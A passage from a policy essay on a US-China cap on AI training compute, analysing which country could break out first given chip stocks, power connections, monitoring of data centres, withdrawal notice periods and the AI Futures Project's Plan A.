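| 10^26 | 16-bit | 48 days | 3.4 days | 45 days |
| 10^27 | 8-bit | 241 days | 17 days | 224 days |
| 10^27 | 16-bit | 482 days | 34 days | 448 days |

At a ratio of 14, the American head start is 93 percent of China's own training time. Doubling the size of Colossus 2 would raise the head start only from 22 days to 23, while doubling Horinger would cut it to 10. Once the American fleet is several times larger than China's, adding to it barely changes the head start, which depends mostly on how long China's own run would take.

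Cunningham estimated that the training run for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 used about 10^25 operations, so a head start of about three weeks could determine the outcome of a run ten times as large.

But the final run is only part of the work. Developers first do experiments to choose their methods, and some runs fail. If, for example, experiments took nine times as much computing as a 10^26-operation run, the whole project would need 10^27 operations, and Horinger would need a head start of more than seven months. A state that had obeyed a ban on AI research for years might need more experiments than a company does today, although China could do some of them on its lesser chips.

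### Chips left running in their data centers

Scher and colleagues propose a cap that would leave chips serving customers. Under such a cap, either country could switch those chips to training in less than a month. Electricity gives China no advantage in this case, so the country with the larger fleet of running chips finishes first.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations. Horinger could pass it in under six hours and Colossus 2 in about 25 minutes. Neither country would gain much by doing so, because models beyond that limit already exist, and a government willing to break a treaty would presumably want something better than those.

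China would still finish first if it began a 10^26 run at Horinger in secret and the United States took more than 22 days to notice and start its own. Inspectors stationed at a declared site would probably see the change in network traffic much sooner.

An undeclared site is harder to deal with. Under the draft, an accused country has five days to explain itself, and a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the agreement's Executive Council. The first two members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. American intelligence agencies would still be looking for undeclared sites, but they might need more than three weeks to be sure.

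### Chips in storage

Ready power matters most if a cap takes chips out of their data centers and puts them in storage, because each country then has to find halls with working power connections before it can train anything. Say China needs three months to install its chips in western halls that have kept their power. The United States could match that if owners have kept their connections, but it might need eight months with temporary generators or at least twelve with new grid connections.

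| Source of American power | US activation | China's head start | Winner, 10^26 run | Winner, 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections that owners kept | 3 months | none | United States | United States |
| Temporary generators | 8 months | about 150 days | China | United States |
| New grid connection at its quickest | 12 months | about 270 days | China | China |

These results use the 8-bit figures. In 16-bit arithmetic, the United States would finish the 10^27 run first even after waiting a year for the grid.

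The table gives each country one site, which overstates China's position because the United States has many sites and needs to keep only some of them connected. Matching China's entire early-2026 stock of 1.8 million H100e with H100s would take the United States about 3.5 gigawatts of grid power, or 16 percent of the roughly 22 gigawatts that American AI data centers had at the end of 2025. Matching the 3 million H100e that China might have by the end of 2026 would take 27 percent. The United States would therefore have to lose about three-quarters of its AI data centers' grid connections before China could power more AI compute than the United States, and an even larger share if American data centers used newer, more efficient chips.

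Installation takes longer for a larger fleet, which helps China a little. At the pace xAI reached in Memphis (75,000 chips in 22 days), a crew would need about 33 days to install Horinger's 113,000 Ascend chips and more than four months to install the 440,000 Nvidia B200s that a site like Colossus 2 might hold. But training could begin before the American crew finished. After 33 days, the crew would have installed about 280,000 H100e, three and a half times Horinger's capacity.

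### A long cap with growing stockpiles

A breakout could need tens of gigawatts if a cap lasts for years and chips pile up in the meantime. Suppose the cap runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, factories keep making chips, and both countries store the new ones. If Huawei adds one million H100e a year, China's stock grows from about 3 million to 7 million. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, running the whole stock would take 19 gigawatts from the grid. With the most optimistic supply, the stock could reach 16 million and need 44 gigawatts.

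The American stock would grow from about 33 million to 105 million H100e even if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level. Nvidia's newer chips use less electricity for the same computing. If the power used by the rest of the server falls in proportion, B200s need about 1.1 kilowatts from the grid per H100e, and the American stock of 105 million would need nearly 120 gigawatts. The next table shows how many H100e the United States could run with less electricity than that, and compares that number with a fully powered Chinese fleet.

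| American power for AI | American chips running | Ratio if China has 7 million | Ratio if China has 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 120 GW | 105 million | 15 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 22 GW, the 2025 level | 20 million | 2.8 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 11 GW, half the 2025 level | 10 million | 1.4 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |

Power can erase most of America's advantage in chips, but China gets the larger running fleet only in the bottom right corner. In that case, the United States would have to buy chips for four years while letting half its connections lapse. China would need the optimistic chip supply and AI halls with about 34 gigawatts of IT power, far more than its empty space could provide today. But China would have four years to build the halls, and Scher and colleagues propose no limit on buildings or substations.

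Companies also seem to have little reason to keep buying chips they couldn't switch on. If they could use the new chips to serve customers, they would connect them to power, and electricity would again delay neither country. A large idle stockpile makes more sense as a government reserve, which the MIRI draft's production limits are meant to prevent.

### Which assumptions change the winner

The table below starts from the 10^27 run in 8-bit arithmetic and uses the 150-day head start China would have if the United States had to rely on generators.

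| Change | Head start China needs | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 224 days | United States |
| American site 100 times Horinger's size | 239 days | United States |
| Huawei's chips reach 15 percent of peak instead of 30 | 465 days | United States |
| Experiments need nine times as much computing as the run | 2,239 days | United States |
| China pools 1 million H100e and the United States 8 million | 17 days | China |
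| Three years of better algorithms shrink the run 27-fold | 8 days | China |

Electricity could help China most with pooling chips. One million H100e would need about 2.7 gigawatts from the grid, ideally in one place. China could probably provide that near its western coal plants sooner than the United States could provide a new connection of that size. But the government would first have to take the chips from dozens of owners and move them, and the chips' software might not work together.

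Better algorithms are more worrying for anyone designing a cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued in secret during a pause, training would become so short that whoever started training first would finish first. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research into more efficient training as well as large runs. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, since a few researchers with a small cluster are much easier to hide than a gigawatt data center.

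### Gan's clock

The cases so far cover which country finishes first once both are racing. Gan asks how long each country has to react when the other cheats, and when that is enough time for an agreement to hold.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

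During a pause neither country's models improve, but Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year in, and 5.74 months if it starts two years in. The leader has the same amount of time to respond, if it can restart at once.

Gan then gives each outcome a value to a government:

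- 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer
- 2.5 for mutual restraint, before the cost of monitoring
- 1.0 for an open race
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances

A cheat caught in time gets only 1.0, because the other side restarts and the race resumes. Monitoring has to make that likely enough to deter cheating, and a shorter window requires more monitoring. But neither government will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 minus 1.0. In the example, that gain buys at most 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. The shortest window that still works is

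**critical window = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / 0.0556 = 6.89 months**

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

### A slow power connection as a restart delay

If the leader needs time to restart, its response window shrinks by that amount. A slow power connection would have this effect if the United States had to power up stored chips before responding. Gan calculates the results for delays of up to two months. The rows for three and four months come from interpolating between the published catch-up times.

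| Delay before the leader can restart | Catch-up time needed | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| 1 month | 7.9 months | month 14.8 |
| 2 months | 8.9 months | month 10.9 |
| 3 months | 9.9 months | about month 7 |
| 4 months | 10.9 months | about month 4 |
| More than 5.1 months | over 12 months | never |

If American chips stayed in powered data centers, the delay would be under a month and the agreement could last more than a year. Generators took three to eight months at xAI's sites, and a new grid connection takes at least a year. So in this model, an agreement that stored all American chips without keeping their grid connections might never be worth signing. In practice, the United States would probably restart with only some of its chips, which would weaken its response more than delay it.

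Ready power also makes an agreement safer in one respect. China's surplus would let it respond quickly to an American breakout, and an American government that knew this would have less reason to try one. But the same substations shorten the time either country would need to break out.

The dates depend heavily on Gan's inputs, which are illustrative. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes any agreement unworkable. If the follower matched the leader's computing capacity but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement to work at the baseline monitoring cost.

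The assumed growth rate looks too high for China. Its domestic stock should grow from about 1.8 million to 3 million H100e during 2026, doubling roughly every 16 months. Slower growth would keep the window open longer, and a treaty limit on chip production would slow growth further.

"Holds" is also too strong a word. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheat has a 68 percent chance of going undetected for long enough to catch up. The 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a government with exactly these payoffs, but most governments would want better odds before trusting a rival. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, so the loss would be decisive only if the follower did something important with its temporary lead.

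### Counting powered halls as well as chips

Inspectors who count chips can tell how large a breakout could be. To tell how soon one could start, they would also need to know how many empty halls have working power and cooling.

Scher and colleagues would monitor electricity use mainly to find chips already running. Inspectors could measure power at declared sites, and intelligence agencies could look for unexplained consumption elsewhere, including at aluminum smelters that might hide a data center. This would miss an empty hall, which uses almost no electricity until someone fills it with chips. Each country could instead declare the size of every large hall's grid connection and how much heat its cooling can remove. Satellites could partly verify the declared cooling capacity.

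Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. Those figures are encouraging for halls that already contain chips, but unused space is harder to assess. Much of China's unused rack capacity is in halls that can't cool AI servers, so a simple total would greatly exaggerate how much is ready for AI. Inspectors would have to judge each hall, including ones that store bank or government data.

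A more basic objection is that power isn't specific to AI. A government could put up prefabricated data halls beside an aluminum smelter's substation, so inspectors could count every existing data center correctly and still miss the quickest place to build another.

### Limiting connected capacity

Countries could also limit the power connected to AI halls, perhaps to what their permitted chips use plus a small margin. The halls would then have little spare power to run stored chips. In the long-cap case, this would stop either side from preparing tens of gigawatts of capacity for when the agreement ended.

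China would have good reason to refuse an equal limit in gigawatts. With 5 gigawatts from the grid, it could run about 1.8 million H100e at Horinger's ratio, while the United States could run 4.5 million H100e using B200s. The limit would also allow more compute as chips improved, unless the parties accepted Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on designing more efficient chips.

Even a small margin may be too much. A margin of 10 percent over the power needed for China's early-2026 chip stock is about half a gigawatt, enough to run 180,000 H100e. At 30 percent of peak performance, those chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 11 days. The limit also wouldn't stop a government from switching chips that already serve customers to training, because that requires no new power.

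Enforcement would probably be unequal too. The surest way to disable a data hall is to remove its electrical transformers. American buyers often wait years for large ones, while China is a major producer, so the United States might need much longer than China to restart its halls if the agreement failed. That would add to the restart delay that makes Gan's agreement fail early.

### Notice before leaving

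A notice period can offset slow power if both countries are allowed to connect halls and install chips during it, but not to train. In the storage example, China needs three months to activate and the United States needs eight with generators. Finke recommends four months' notice. When that period ended, China would be ready and the United States would need another four months, so China's head start would shrink only from five months to four. Twelve months' notice would eliminate the head start.

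Finke's four-month withdrawal period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider. A longer period would keep them bound by the limit while the outsider moved ahead. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. Finke says the right period could change if data centers became quicker to build or if members could reliably monitor outsiders' chips.

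Scher and colleagues want the departing state to spend a twelve-month notice period giving up its chips rather than preparing to use them. This is safer if the state complies, but few governments would leave an AI treaty if leaving meant losing their AI chips. A government that wanted to race would have a strong reason to skip the notice and start in secret. Any notice period has this weakness, and a longer or stricter one makes it worse.

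A fixed end date gives everyone much longer to prepare. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse could get ready beforehand, which might force members to tighten the rules. The United States could use the time to solve its power problem, since even a slow grid connection can be completed during a cap of several years. Both countries could then start training the day the cap ended.

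### How Plan A handles a collapse

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, set out in its scenario *AI 2040*. The two countries make the deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. They keep adding computing capacity throughout, partly so that they can use safer but less efficient methods. *AI 2040* acknowledges that this makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because both sides could return to racing with far more chips than before.

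Their remedy is to put each country's new chips within easy reach of the other. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal fell apart, neither could defend its sites, but each could destroy its chips before the other seized them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips set aside in advance in "cold storage", with relative sizes that reflect the balance of power before the deal. Scher and colleagues mention putting data centers in third countries too, along with switches that would let each side permanently shut off the other's chips, but they leave both out of their main draft.

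If this worked, China couldn't use its electricity surplus to run most of its new chips, because they would be in Canada or broken up. But the reserve has the same problem as the storage case. A million American H100s taken out of cold storage would need nearly 2 gigawatts from the grid to run. If nobody had kept that power available, China could get a head start of months, even though the reserve was meant to be fair. The deal would have to cover power for the reserve as well as the number of chips in it.

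The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A offers no agreed way to settle disputes short of destroying the chips. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until they agree to ban a new training method. The essay also doubts that China would accept such an invasive deal, since it may not expect to fall behind. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want one.

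Political feasibility is a problem for every cap, but especially for one this elaborate. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even the people proposing the plan give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host what might become military targets.

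Either country might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that China could do so if it thought the American economy depended more on AI chips than its own did. The author adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI breakout had begun. If an empty hall suddenly drew 200 megawatts, that would be a fairly clear sign that someone had taken chips out of storage, but it would be much harder to tell that a running data center had switched from serving customers to training.
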